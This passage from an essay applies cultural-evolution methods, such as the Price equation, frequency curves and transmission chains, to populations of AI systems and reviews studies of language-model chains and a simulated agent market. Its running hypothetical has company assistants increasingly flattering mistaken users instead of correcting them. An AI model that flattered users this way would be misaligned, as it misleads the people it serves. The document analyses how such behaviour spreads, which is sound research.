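Lewens raises a more basic doubt about applying the equation to culture. The equation requires researchers to count a member's descendants without considering whether they resemble it. Price thought this was possible far outside biology. One of his examples was Mussorgsky's *Pictures at an Exhibition*, a suite based on 11 of the 400 works in an exhibition of the artist Victor Hartmann's work. One can count the bars of music that each picture inspired without asking whether the music resembles the picture.

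Lewens argues that in culture it is often unclear who descends from whom. He imagines an outgoing inventor, Oswald, whose mediocre gadget gets a lot of attention, and a shy one, Simon, whose excellent gadget nobody notices. People who see Oswald's gadget think they can do better, and many build one just like Simon's, because his design is intuitive and the materials are cheap.

Simon's gadget cannot be the ancestor of these new gadgets, because their builders never saw it. If Oswald's is the ancestor, the equation gives strong selection for a design that nobody wanted and an even stronger transmission term in the opposite direction. Lewens thinks this greatly exaggerates Oswald's role. El Mouden and colleagues, who adapted the equation to culture, define a cultural ancestor as someone who influenced the trait. Lewens objects that influence depends partly on resemblance, which the count of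 descendants is supposed to leave out.

Lewens also describes a case in which parentage is clear but the split is still misleading. Good bakers have many followers, poor bakers have few, and every follower ends up using the technique of the baker they admire. The followers may have copied it step by step. Or talented followers may admire talented bakers and invent the same good technique independently, while less talented followers admire less talented bakers and independently invent the same poor one. In both cases, descendants match their ancestors, so the transmission term is zero and the equation attributes the whole improvement to selection. Lewens finds this wrong in the second case, because the followers' own skill contributed much of the improvement. The factors that make a technique easy to reinvent can therefore contribute to either term, depending on whether the ancestors already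 used it.

How serious these objections are for AI depends on what is counted as the population. A company that derives each prompt from one old prompt can record every prompt's parent. Nobody could make such a record for the Sydney persona, because a model learns from an enormous number of texts and no single post is the persona's parent. The baking problem can arise even with a perfect record. If a flattering prompt has a flattering parent, the model that did the rewording may have kept the tone or added it independently, and the record alone does not show which.

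### Choosing the unit to fit the question

Nettle agrees that the equation is a tautology and predicts nothing, but argues that rewriting a change as two terms can still reveal something. The total alone does not show whether successful ancestors had more of the trait or whether descendants differed from their ancestors. The split is informative as long as researchers choose the population and the step for a stated purpose, and do not treat the result as a general fact about how the trait spreads.

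Beheim and Baldini extended the Price equation to six terms, for reproductive success, differences between parents and children, deaths, immigration, emigration, and changes of mind during a person's life. They tested it on a simulated island where the population grew from about 1,000 settlers to 8,000 people over 270 years, with a census every five years. Some settlers followed "Snoobism", an invented belief system that encourages large families and safe, frugal living.

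For the first century, the share of Snoobs stayed at around 20–25%, but the six terms showed opposing effects behind that stability. Snoobs had more children and lived longer, while more people abandoned Snoobism than adopted it. Later, more people adopted it than abandoned it, and by the end almost everyone was a Snoob. Children nearly always started with their parents' beliefs, so differences between parents and children contributed very little.

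The terms did not explain why the balance had turned, but Beheim and Baldini used them to decide where to look for the cause. They then compared 13 models of how people might change their minds. The four that fitted best all involved following the majority, and the simulation had used a rule of this kind.

Beheim and Baldini caution that snoobs may have more children because of their beliefs, because of something else they share, such as income, or by chance. The terms in their equation also affect one another. Snoobs died less often partly because they were younger on average, and they were younger because they had more children. The researchers call the equation only one possible way to divide the change, and recommend adapting it to the question and the data.

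Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, applied the same approach to real records to find out whether the topics of novels change because authors change their interests or because new authors replace old ones. They used 23,162 works of fiction by 6,177 authors, published between 1850 and 1940. They divided each change in a topic's frequency into the effects of authors starting their careers, authors ending them, and authors changing topics in between.

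The method was first tested on simulated careers. When each generation of authors kept to its own topics, the change appeared under arrivals and departures. When an event such as a war turned authors of all ages to a new topic, the change appeared under individual change. In the real data, the turnover of authors mattered more than individual change, and arrivals had almost twice the effect of departures.

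This result depends on counting authors as the population. A published novel does not change its topic, so if the population were novels, individual change would be zero by construction, just as the transmission term is zero for a model's answers. Authors are the right unit here because the question was whether authors change or others replace them. Sobchuk and Beheim also warn that adding terms without a good reason can produce spurious correlations.

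The same approach works for a market in AI products. Suppose two assistants have equal numbers of users. One flatters mistaken users 60% of the time and the other 20%, so the average rate across users is 40%. Over the next year, the more flattering product's share of users grows to 75%, and updates raise each product's flattery rate by 5 percentage points. The average rises to 55%.

| Members of the population | Selection term | Transmission term |
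|---|---|---|
| Products, weighted by their users | +10 points | +5 points |
| Users | 0 | +15 points |
| Answers | +15 points | 0 |

Products are the right population for asking whether users' choices or vendors' updates did more to increase flattery. Users moving to the more flattering product added 10 points, and the updates added 5. Counting users does not separate these causes, because each user is still there at the end of the year and meets more flattery, whether they switched products or their product was updated. Counting answers does not separate them either, because both causes then appear as changes in which answers are common.

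## Why a single frequency curve fits both explanations

To split a change with the Price equation, researchers need to know which items descended from which. Often they know only how common a trait was at successive times. For the invented company, they would know only that the share of assistants that flatter went from 10% to 20%, then 36%, then 56%. These figures fit selection and biased transformation equally well unless researchers add assumptions about how each process behaves over time.

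### Two formulas for four percentages

Let p be the share of flattering assistants in one round and p′ the share in the next. If selection acts alone and flattering assistants have a relative success of w, the replicator equation becomes

p′ = wp ÷ (wp + 1 − p)

The formula is simpler using odds. The odds r are the number of flattering assistants for each correcting one, or p ÷ (1 − p). Selection multiplies the odds by w at every step, so r′ = wr. In the four rounds the odds are 0.111, 0.25, 0.563 and 1.27, each 2.25 times the one before.

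If transformation acts alone and a share v of correcting prompts become flattering ones, then

p′ = p + v(1 − p)

Solving for v gives (p′ − p) ÷ (1 − p), which is 11%, 20% and 31% for the three steps.

The same calculations work for any rising curve that stays above zero and below 100%. The ratio of the new odds to the old is always above 1, so it can serve as the relative success for that step. The gain divided by the remaining share of correcting assistants is always between 0 and 1, so it can serve as the conversion rate. If the rates may differ from step to step, each explanation has one adjustable number for every observed change, so a perfect fit is guaranteed and is not evidence for either. The only exception is a rise from zero, which selection cannot produce.

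Mixtures fit too. The first step, from 10% to 20%, is consistent with every combination in which w = 2.25 − 11.25v:

| Correcting prompts that become flattering | Relative success of flattering assistants |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 |
| 5% | 1.69 |
| 11.1% | 1 |
| 15% | 0.56 |

In the last row, flattering assistants leave only about half as many successors as correcting ones, yet their share still doubles. So the curve doesn't even show whether selection favored or disfavored flattery.

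Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine its value. When the rates can vary freely, relative success is not identifiable from frequencies. Checking a million assistants in each round instead of a hundred would make the percentages more precise, but every row of the table would still fit them.

### What constant rates add

The problem changes if both rates are the same in every round. Assume also that there are only two variants and no noise, and let u be the share of flattering assistants' successors that turn out to be correcting ones. For each correcting assistant there are r flattering ones, which leave wr successors, and a share u of these change type. The correcting assistant leaves one successor, which flatters with probability v. The next odds are therefore

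r′ = [w(1 − u)r + v] ÷ [wur + (1 − v)]

This has the form r′ = (ar + b) ÷ (cr + d), where a, b, c and d are the entries of the impact matrix. Multiplying all four by the same number leaves r′ unchanged, so only three of them are free. Four consecutive measurements give three steps, and each step gives one equation:

ar + b = r′(cr + d)

Three equations are enough to find the three unknowns, provided the shares keep changing. Each correcting assistant leaves one successor, so b + d = 1, which gives w = a + c, v = b and u = c ÷ (a + c). For the flattery series, this gives a relative success of 2.25 and no conversion in either direction.

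One can also see this without solving the equations. The factor by which the odds grow is

r′ ÷ r = (a + b/r) ÷ (cr + d)

If there is any conversion, b or c is above zero, and the odds grow by a smaller factor as r rises. So with constant rates, only pure selection can make the odds grow by the same factor each time, as they do here.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of constant rates. Suppose the company shows its rewording model a sample of current prompts as a guide to house style, so that the model's slant towards flattery grows as flattery becomes more common. If the conversion rate is 1.25p ÷ (1 + 1.25p) when flattery's share is p, it will be 11%, 20% and 31% in the three steps. The curve is then identical to the selection curve over the four rounds and in every later round. A real model would follow this rule exactly only by coincidence, but a model that followed it roughly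 would be hard to tell from selection.

### How noise weakens the result

Even if the rates are constant, quite different combinations of them can produce similar percentages. Starting from 10%, here are two of them:

| | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative success 2.25, no conversion | 20.0% | 36.0% | 55.9% |
| Relative success 2, 2.2% of correcting prompts convert | 20.0% | 34.8% | 52.7% |

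If the company tests a hundred randomly chosen assistants per round, the standard error is about 5 percentage points in the later rounds, more than the largest gap in the table. It would have to test about a thousand per round to reduce the standard error to half that gap.

Estimating all three rates at once is even less reliable. Rounded to whole percentages, the second series is 10%, 20%, 35% and 53%. Solving the equations for these figures gives a relative success of 2.1, which means strong selection, and conversion rates of 1.7% for correcting prompts and 1.8% for flattering prompts. These estimates are fairly close to the true values. But if misjudging one assistant in a hundred changes the second figure to 21%, the estimated relative success falls to 0.96, which means almost no selection, and the conversion rate for flattering prompts becomes −39%, which is impossible.

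Data from more rounds would help tell the two explanations apart, especially data from early rounds. Suppose only 0.1% of assistants flatter at first. With a relative success of 2.25 and no conversion, 0.2% flatter in the next round. With a relative success of 2 and 2.2% conversion, 2.4% do. The difference is large because selection can only multiply the few existing flatterers, while conversion acts on the correcting assistants, who are nearly the whole population. Records of a trait's first appearance are therefore more informative than equally precise records from the middle of its rise.

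### The shape of the curve

A less demanding test uses only the general shape of the curve. If the company's relative success stayed at 2.25, the share of flatterers would rise by 10, 16, 20, 18 and 12 percentage points in successive rounds. This curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. With a constant conversion rate of 11%, the gains would be 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 points. Researchers call this curve r-shaped because it is steepest at the start. In Mesoudi's simulation of a trait that varies continuously, transformation instead produces a straight rise that stops at the maximum.

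Henrich (2001) used this contrast in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations* to argue that selection usually drives the spread of innovations. The S-shaped curve is one of the most robust findings in diffusion research, which by then included more than 3,000 studies. In Henrich's models, biased transmission consistently produced S-curves. When people could also learn individually from their environment, S-curves appeared only if biased transmission predominated. Animal behavior researchers have used a similar test to decide whether a habit spread by social learning or each animal discovered it alone.

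The test fails if learners differ from one another. For example, each rewording might make a prompt slightly warmer, and an assistant might start to flatter once its prompt is warm enough. Each assistant leaves one successor, so there is no selection. Some prompts start further from the threshold or warm more slowly, so assistants start to flatter at different times. If those times follow a bell curve centred 2.7 rounds after the first measurement, with a standard deviation of 2.1 rounds, the share of assistants that flatter will be 10%, 21%, 37% and 56% at the first four measurements. These figures are within about one percentage point of the selection series, and the full curve is S-shaped.

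Only some kinds of variation produce an S-curve. If each correcting prompt had its own constant chance of converting, the most susceptible would convert first, and the curve would flatten sooner than if all prompts had the same chance. An S-curve needs something that delays the typical conversion, such as a threshold or an intermediate step. For example, if prompts had to become evasive before they could become flattering, there would be few evasive prompts to convert at first.

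*The effect of task structure on diffusion dynamics* (Hoppitt, Kandler and colleagues, 2010) similarly found that, in animals, social learning makes an S-curve more likely but entirely asocial processes can produce one too. A separate paper by Hoppitt (2010) cites work in which social transmission produced an r-shaped curve, so the lack of an S-curve doesn't rule out social transmission either. The shape of the curve can count against a particular model, such as conversion at one constant rate for everyone, but it cannot rule out biased transformation in general.

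### English verbs

The best-known attempt to detect selection in a cultural frequency series concerns English verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck". In *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017) collected 704,081 uses of 36 such verbs from American texts dated 1810 to 2009. They wanted to know whether the changes needed a directional cause or random drift was enough.

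They used the Frequency Increment Test, which comes from population genetics. The test divides each change in a variant's share by a measure of how much drift would typically move it:

scaled change = (p′ − p) ÷ √(2p(1 − p) × time elapsed)

Drift moves a share most when the two variants are about equally common and when a long time passes between measurements. It is equally likely to move the share up or down, so the scaled changes should average about zero. A t-test then checks whether their average is further from zero than chance would explain.

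Six verbs passed this test at the usual 5% level. Four were becoming irregular ("lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove") and two regular ("weaved" and "smelled"). The false-discovery rate was 30%, so about two of the six were probably false positives. Drift was enough to explain the change in most verbs, including "burnt" and "spilt", which linguists had described as becoming regular. Drift can also produce an S-curve when researchers group the data into long periods, which is another reason to distrust the shape of a curve.

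Mesoudi objects that an increase in one direction is consistent with selection, biased transformation or both. In the flattery series, for example, the three scaled changes are 0.24, 0.28 and 0.29, and the test rejects drift with a p-value of about 0.004. The result would be the same whether the company copied flattering prompts more often or reworded correcting ones, because the test uses only the percentages.

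Newberry and colleagues' explanations could involve either process. They suggest that "dove" gained from its rhyme with "drove", which became more common as cars spread. A speaker who has heard both "dived" and "dove" may prefer the one that rhymes, which is selection. But a speaker who has heard only "dived" may produce "dove" by analogy, which is biased transformation. They cite psychological studies in which people were willing to copy or invent irregular forms, such as "splung" as the past tense of the made-up verb "spling".

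"Detecting evolutionary forces in language change" also examines how "You say not" became "You do not say". The test did not reject drift for "do" in questions, but it did for negative statements and commands. The paper suggests that "do" became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then extended it to other sentences for consistency or ease. Speakers who hear the old construction and rebuild it with "do" are transforming it.

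Mesoudi's objection does not affect the finding that some of these changes were not drift. Newberry and colleagues count any bias in copying as selection, which makes their term almost as broad as "attraction" in its broad sense. Their test compares drift with directional change of any kind. Readers who take "selection" in the narrower sense will wrongly think that the study distinguished selection from attraction.

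### The choice of time periods

Even the comparison with drift depends on how researchers prepare the data. A rare verb may not appear in some years, so researchers have to combine years into longer periods, or bins. Newberry and colleagues divided each verb's data into 6 to 13 bins with roughly equal numbers of uses. For "light", the first bin covered 1810 to 1863 and the last only 1994 to 2009.

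In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) repeated the analysis with 13 ways of choosing the bins. The overall picture held, with the test flagging between three and seven verbs for most choices, but the verbs it flagged often changed. It flagged "sneak" with almost all of the variable-length bins and with none of the fixed-length ones. Only "light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" were flagged with most choices, and no verb gave an unambiguous signal of selection.

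Long time bins can hide a rapid change, as they do for the verb "burn". In ten-year bins, the regular form "burned" rises from 36% to 62% to 82% over the first three decades, which looks like strong selection. In the original, longer bins, it is already at 86% in the first period, so most of the rise does not appear.

In simulations with known selection strengths, the test wrongly detected selection about 5% of the time on unbinned data and more often on binned data. It could also fail to detect very strong selection, because the change happened too quickly to show up in a few wide bins. With ten bins and an advantage of 10% per generation, the test failed to detect selection more than 90% of the time.

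Some errors entered the data before any statistical analysis. Many of the later uses of "spilt" were adjectives, as in "spilt milk", rather than past tenses. In the earliest bin, 44% of the supposed past-tense uses of "wet" were something else. The AI equivalent would be a classifier that labels ordinary politeness as flattery. If its error rate changed over time, the errors could create a trend that neither selection nor transformation had caused.

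Karjus and colleagues, like Newberry and colleagues, compared selection with drift. Their results do not bear on biased transformation, except that any method for detecting it in the same data would face the same problems. They also repeat a suggestion from Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato that researchers use such data to exclude processes that probably did not produce a change, instead of trying to identify the one that did. That seems a reasonable way to use frequency curves in general.

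### Later methods

Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks*, trained a neural network to label a frequency series as drift or selection. There are no large collections of real changes with known causes, so they generated examples, half with selection and half without. They added random errors and varied the bins to make the examples more realistic. The network gave 24 of the 36 verbs the same label regardless of the bins used, and it labeled more verbs as selection than the earlier test had.

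Karsdorp and colleagues generated the selection examples with the selection formula given above, writing w as 1 + β. None of the examples included conversion between variants, so the network had no label for biased transformation. It would have to classify a series produced by transformation as either drift or selection, and it would probably classify a steady rise as selection.

In *Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change*, Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) estimated the population size and selection strength that made each series most probable. They then compared the best model with selection to the best model without it. Unlike the Frequency Increment Test, their method does not assume that the changes follow a normal distribution, which they often don't. They found the clearest signs of selection in ten verbs, of which four were becoming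 irregular ("catch", "light", "wake" and "quit") and six regular ("learn", "lean", "burn", "smell", "dwell" and "spill").

This method, too, compares drift with directional change. Guerrero Montero and colleagues say that their selection strength covers every factor that could systematically raise or lower a variant's share. The method could give a misleading history of a population with constant conversion and no selection. At a conversion rate of 11%, the odds of flattery grow by successive factors of 2.25, 1.63 and 1.43. An analyst who assumed selection would conclude that flattery's advantage was fading, even though nothing about the company had changed.

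Guerrero Montero and colleagues learned more about causes by comparing groups of verbs. Regular past tenses of verbs ending in *d* or *t* contain a repeated consonant sound, as in "betted". If speakers dislike the repetition, they should favour irregular forms more for these verbs than for others, and they did. This supports an explanation based on ease of pronunciation, but it doesn't show whether speakers prefer "bet" when they have heard both forms or shorten "betted" as they speak.

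Newberry and Plotkin (2021), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, allowed a variant's success to depend on how common it is. In American records of first names, names given to about one baby in 10,000 grew by 1.4% a year, while those given to more than one in 100 declined by 1.6%. The data were clearly inconsistent with neutral copying, in which a name's popularity doesn't affect its success. But in the model, innovation creates new names and never turns one existing name into another. If parents heard "Catherine" and wrote "Katherine", the switch would appear in the model as a difference in success between the two spellings. The study therefore tests one form of selection against drift.

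Researchers could in principle add conversion to any of these models. *Neutral evolution* (Blythe, 2011) describes neutral models that already include it under the name of mutation, and reports Reali and Griffiths's result that learners' prior expectations have the same effect as mutation between variants. A bias in how people reconstruct words could therefore belong to the null model in one study and count as selection in another. Blythe notes that population geneticists can measure reproduction and mutation rates independently, but researchers cannot observe these rates directly in culture. Without such measurements, adding conversion mostly adds another rate that researchers can barely estimate from the frequencies.

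### Data that would break the tie

Checking the prompts' parentage is the most direct way to tell the company's two histories apart, and a small sample is enough. If transformation caused the change, half of the new flattering prompts in the first step have correcting parents, so the chance of finding no such parents in a sample of ten is about one in a thousand.

Parentage also helps with the harder comparison between a relative success of 2.25 without conversion and a relative success of 2 with 2.2% conversion. The two cases give the same percentage of flatterers in the second round, to within a tenth of a percentage point. With conversion, however, about 9% of the flattering prompts in that round have correcting parents, so a sample of fifty flattering prompts would include at least one of these 99% of the time.

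Records of this kind are rare for human culture, though simulations can supply them. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* (Gong, Shuai and colleagues, 2012) applied the Price equation to simulated language change. It examined several factors, including transmission errors, and identified only a variant's prestige as a selective pressure. The order in which individuals acquire a trait, which Hoppitt proposed using for animals, is a partial substitute for such records. It can suggest who learned from whom, but Hoppitt and colleagues warn that the structure of a task can make this kind of analysis misleading too.

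Repeated runs could separate conversion from relative success. If the company could restart the process with no flattering assistants, the share of flatterers in the next round would be the conversion rate towards flattery. If it started with only flatterers, the share of non-flatterers in the next round would be the conversion rate away from it. A third run with a mixed population would give the relative success. Several runs from each starting point would average out luck, which has no consistent direction. These runs would not detect the rewording model whose slant grows with the share of flatterers, because that model converts nothing when there are no flatterers to imitate.

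Historians cannot rerun the past, but they can compare how a trait changed in different regions. Hyafil and Baumard (2022), in *Evoked and transmitted culture models*, developed a method that tracks a trait across several connected regions, along with outside conditions such as income. It estimates how much of the trait came from earlier generations, from neighbouring regions and from people's responses to local conditions. The method therefore separates transmission from responses to the environment, but not selection from biased transformation, since a trait that passes between neighbours may spread through either.

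The third kind of evidence is a change imposed from outside. Guerrero Montero and colleagues examined Spanish words whose official spelling changed in the 18th and 19th centuries. Their method dated the reforms fairly accurately from the spelling frequencies alone, so a sudden change in the forces acting on a word can be detected in its frequency curve. But a spelling reform can act through both selection and attraction. Writers may choose the new spelling over the old one, and printers may correct the old spelling when they reprint a text.

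An intervention can distinguish the two explanations only if it changes one process and leaves the other alone. Suppose that, when 36% of its assistants flatter, the company chooses parents at random for one round but produces the new prompts as before. The share will stay near 36% if selection caused the rise, but will still reach 56% if transformation caused it. Copying every prompt word for word for one round, while choosing parents as before, would reverse the two predictions. Either intervention would also distinguish selection from the rewording model that produces exactly the same curve.

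## Experiments on AI populations that separate the two

Unlike historians of painting, researchers who work with language models can randomize which items are copied, in their case prompts. They can also give every text exactly one successor. This rules out selection, because no text leaves more descendants than another, so if many different texts change in the same direction, the cause must be biased transformation.

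### Chains without selection

The simplest design is a transmission chain, which works like the children's game of telephone. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), which tests how well AI agents pass on knowledge of a task, models of such chains predict that content will drift towards what the learners already expect.

Suppose each new assistant in a chain sees one reply from its predecessor and infers whether that predecessor is a flattering or a correcting assistant. Flattering assistants flatter in 90% of their replies, and correcting assistants in 10%. Before seeing the reply, each newcomer assigns an 80% probability to its predecessor being the flattering type. By Bayes' rule, a flattering reply raises this to 97%, and a correcting reply lowers it to 31%.

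If newcomers adopt each policy with the probability they assign to it, a correcting assistant has a flattering successor 37% of the time, and a flattering assistant has a correcting successor 9% of the time. These rates balance when 80% of assistants flatter, the share newcomers expected before they saw anything. The first assistant's behavior makes no difference in the long run. Griffiths and Kalish proved the general result in 2007, as Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) explain in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*.

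Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for attractors in 1,800 chains of language models, each 50 steps long. This experiment was separate from the one on stories in social networks. They used six models and 20 starting texts written by people. Depending on the chain, the models had to rephrase the text they received, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. Automatic tools scored every text for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

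For each combination of model, task and property, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores at the two ends of the chains:

final score = I + s × initial score

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves the score toward I ÷ (1 − s), which they call the attractor's position. They define its strength as 1 − s. If I is 0.3 and s is 0.4, for example, the position is 0.5 and the strength is 0.6. A text that starts at 0 would reach 0.3 after 50 steps and 0.42 after 100.

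Every combination had an attractor in this sense. Attraction was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased one. Toxicity quickly fell to around zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4o-mini made them longer. The starting texts and tasks were the same, so this difference must come from the models.

Results after a single step often predicted later results poorly. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

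The measure of strength shows only how far the final score depends on the initial one. A model that replaced every text with an unrelated one would therefore have a strength of 1, even if the results were scattered over the whole scale. With the two Llama models, the positivity scores split into two groups, so the calculated position could lie between them, where there are few texts. The result for toxicity is more convincing because the scores gathered in a narrow peak.

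In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used longer chains but only one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They ran 100 chains for each starting text. At each of a chain's 100 steps, a fresh copy of the model received a message and was told to share the important parts with the next agent.

One text was a 195-word news article with 26 marked details. On average, 8.8 of these survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the town survived in every chain, but half of the hedges disappeared after a single step.

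Another experiment used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. Their average assertiveness initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, they had all converged on about 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest averages had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60.

Movement toward a point from both sides is better evidence of an attractor than a general decline. In a third experiment, the model passed on five posts about a change of career, ranging in tone from flat to ecstatic. All five became less emotional, but they didn't converge. They ended between 1.06 and 3.65 on a seven-point scale, and a post that began at 5.05 ended lower than one that began at 4.02.

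These chains exclude selection among texts, but not selection among the parts of a text. If we count details as the population, a town's name that always survives is more successful than a hedge that soon disappears. The parts can also compete. When Ghafouri and Ferrara passed an environmental argument for new housing along a chain, it kept 34% of its key content by itself but only 14% alongside three other arguments. They also report that the model added signs of uncertainty to overconfident texts, which selection among existing parts could not do. But their score doesn't prove that the model added anything, because deleting words such as "absolute" would also make a text less assertive.

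### Chains that include training

In the experiments above, the models themselves never changed. Guo and colleagues instead trained a chain of models, each on 50,000 passages written by its predecessor. They started each one from the same original model, so that only the text could carry changes forward. They did this for ten generations with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and ran each condition five times.

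They wanted to know whether iterated learning, the theory behind the 80% example, explains more than existing accounts of model collapse, the loss of variety and quality in models trained on model-written text. They made five predictions and asked whether each would help to choose between the theories.

| Prediction | Result for LLaMA-2 after ten generations | Does it favour iterated learning? |
|---|---|---|
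| Rare constructions disappear first | The rarest quarter kept 32% of their diversity, the most common quarter 88% | Partly |
| Verbs become more regular | Regular forms rose from 62% to 87% in English | No |
| Constructions that depend on context disappear before purely grammatical ones | They lasted 4.2 generations on average, against 8.7 | Partly |
| The link between form and meaning first strengthens, then weakens | The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47, then fell to 0.31 | Yes |
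| The distribution of word frequencies narrows | The exponent that describes it fell from 1.07 to 0.82 | No |

The fourth prediction was the critical one. It concerns a score that measures whether sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. Generic accounts of model collapse predict that this score will only decline, whereas iterated learning predicts that it will rise early, because learners favour simple patterns, and then decline if nothing requires the text to communicate.

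The early rise might only have shown that training removed inconsistencies from the original text. To check this, Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with an artificial text that was already completely regular. The score still rose before it fell, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. The fifth measure is also an odd choice, because a lower exponent by itself means word frequencies are more even.

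None of the five predictions was designed to distinguish selection from attraction. Both theories concern what happens when models learn from unfiltered text, so the predictions only help show what kind of transformation occurs.

The first prediction may not require a bias. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, considers a model that generates each word with probability equal to its current frequency, p. A batch of M words will lack a given word with probability (1 − p)^M. A word that makes up one in 10,000 words is missing from a batch of 10,000 about 37% of the time. A word ten times as common is missing from fewer than one in 20,000 such batches. A missing word never returns if the next model learns only from that batch.

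Drift alone can eliminate rare forms. But it does not change a form's expected frequency, so we would not expect it to make verbs more regular on average across a large set. An average shift toward regular verbs is therefore better evidence of biased transformation than the loss of rare constructions is.

### Whether a chain reveals the model or the prompt

Every model in a chain follows an instruction, so a bias in the results may come from the instruction's wording. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations that use language models, tested this by rerunning a telephone game that had originally told agents to pass on messages "as accurately as possible". The audit used GPT-3.5 with three instructions. One asked for accuracy, one did not mention it, and one asked the agents to be as inaccurate as possible. It ran 100 chains of 15 steps for each instruction.

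The researchers measured how similar each message was to the original. Similarity fell significantly faster without the request for accuracy than with it. The chains without that request did not differ significantly from those with the request for inaccuracy (p = 0.079). *The PIMMUR Principles* therefore attributes the high fidelity in the earlier study to that study's instruction.

The first result shows that the rate of change in a chain does not depend on the model alone. The second is less informative, since a p-value of 0.079 does not show that two conditions are the same. Removing the request for accuracy also does not show how the model behaves without a prompt, because the agents still had an instruction to relay the message. Similarity to the original measures only how far messages moved, not whether they moved towards the same place, so the test provides little evidence about attractors.

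It does suggest caution about Ghafouri and Ferrara's news article. They asked the model for the important parts of the message, so it was partly following instructions when it dropped details. The convergence on moderate certainty is harder to explain this way because they gave no instruction about tone.

Researchers can separate the contributions of model and prompt by varying each in turn. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a language model alter a short computer program 300 times in succession. They tried 50 wordings of the instruction, each with three starting programs, and also tested other models. They kept every valid result, so they did not select for how well a program worked. In 87% of chains, more than 93% of the alterations produced a program structure that had appeared before.

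The wording and the model affected how quickly programs converged, but they converged in every condition. Gurkan and colleagues also ran 150 chains with a conventional method, which replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one. These chains did not converge as much, so repeated alteration alone does not explain the result.

Perez and colleagues likewise found similar trends when they reworded their instructions, but changing the task itself had a large effect. Convergence therefore seems to persist when the wording changes, while its endpoint and speed depend on the model and the task. In the company's case, the conversion rate depends on both the rewording model and its instruction, so engineers who tested the model on a different task could get a misleading estimate.

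### Adding selection to the chain

A chain from which researchers have removed selection cannot show that selection is absent outside the laboratory. Text on the internet, for example, passes through many filters before a model learns from it, and Riis lists publication, ranking, moderation and verification among them.

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of a filter by running three versions of their training chain. Each new model learned from all of the previous model's passages in the first version, a random 70% in the second, and the best 70% in the third. To pick the best passages, they used a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, to score them on tests of whether they conveyed their content clearly. The random filter serves as a control because it discards as much text as the quality filter but doesn't favor any kind of passage.

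| Filter | Link between form and meaning after ten generations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| Random 70% | 0.33 |
| Best 70% | 0.48 |

The score began at 0.41. Discarding text at random made no significant difference, but keeping the best passages prevented the decline. Comparing the two filters gives an effect of selection of 0.15, which could not have been measured from the unfiltered chain.

Selection and transformation had opposing effects in this experiment. The share of regular English verb forms rose from 62% to 87% without a filter, but only to 71% with the quality filter, which selected for clear passages.

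Riis derives a compatible result for simple models that predict each word from the few before it. The deeper structure of the published text disappears if the text merely reflects what the models generate, but some of it can last if publication favors quality, correctness or novelty. Riis does not claim that modern language models follow the same equations.

### A market with a neutral control

Pilgrim and colleagues ran their simulated market of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents for 25 rounds at a time. In every round, the agents had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

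An agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. The two markets then charged for different things:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. An agent therefore had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and three wrong answers in a row would bankrupt a new one.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost one unit. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Agents used about 310 at first, which would bankrupt a typical agent in its fifth round.

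To replace a bankrupt agent, Claude rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude's instruction was to vary the prompt, and it did not mention accuracy, cost or the market. The agents did not know the payment rules either and received no feedback, so they could not adjust their strategies.

The neutral runs had no payments or bankruptcies. In each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. This kept the rewriting but removed any link between an agent's behaviour and its number of descendants. The researchers did ten runs of each kind.

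| | First round | Last round | Last round compared with the neutral runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, accuracy market | 37% | 94% | Higher (p = 0.041) |
| Accuracy, token market | 37% | 10% | Lower (p = 0.005) |
| Accuracy, neutral runs | 38% | 67% | |
| Tokens, accuracy market | 312 | 443 | No significant difference (p = 0.212) |
| Tokens, token market | 309 | 160 | Lower (p = 0.002) |
| Tokens, neutral runs | 310 | 383 | |

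Pilgrim and colleagues found that all four changes in the two markets were statistically significant between the first round and the last. They attributed three of them to selection, but not the rise in token use in the accuracy market. Token use also rose in the neutral runs, and the final figures of 443 and 383 were too close, given the variation between runs, to rule out chance as the cause of the difference. Without the neutral runs, they might have attributed all four changes to selection.

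The fall in accuracy in the token market is the most striking of the three, because that market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy. Across all the agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82, since the model usually needs to write out its working to get such problems right. Selection for short answers therefore also favoured wrong ones, just as selection in the hitchhiking experiment changed a trait that nobody had chosen to reward or punish.

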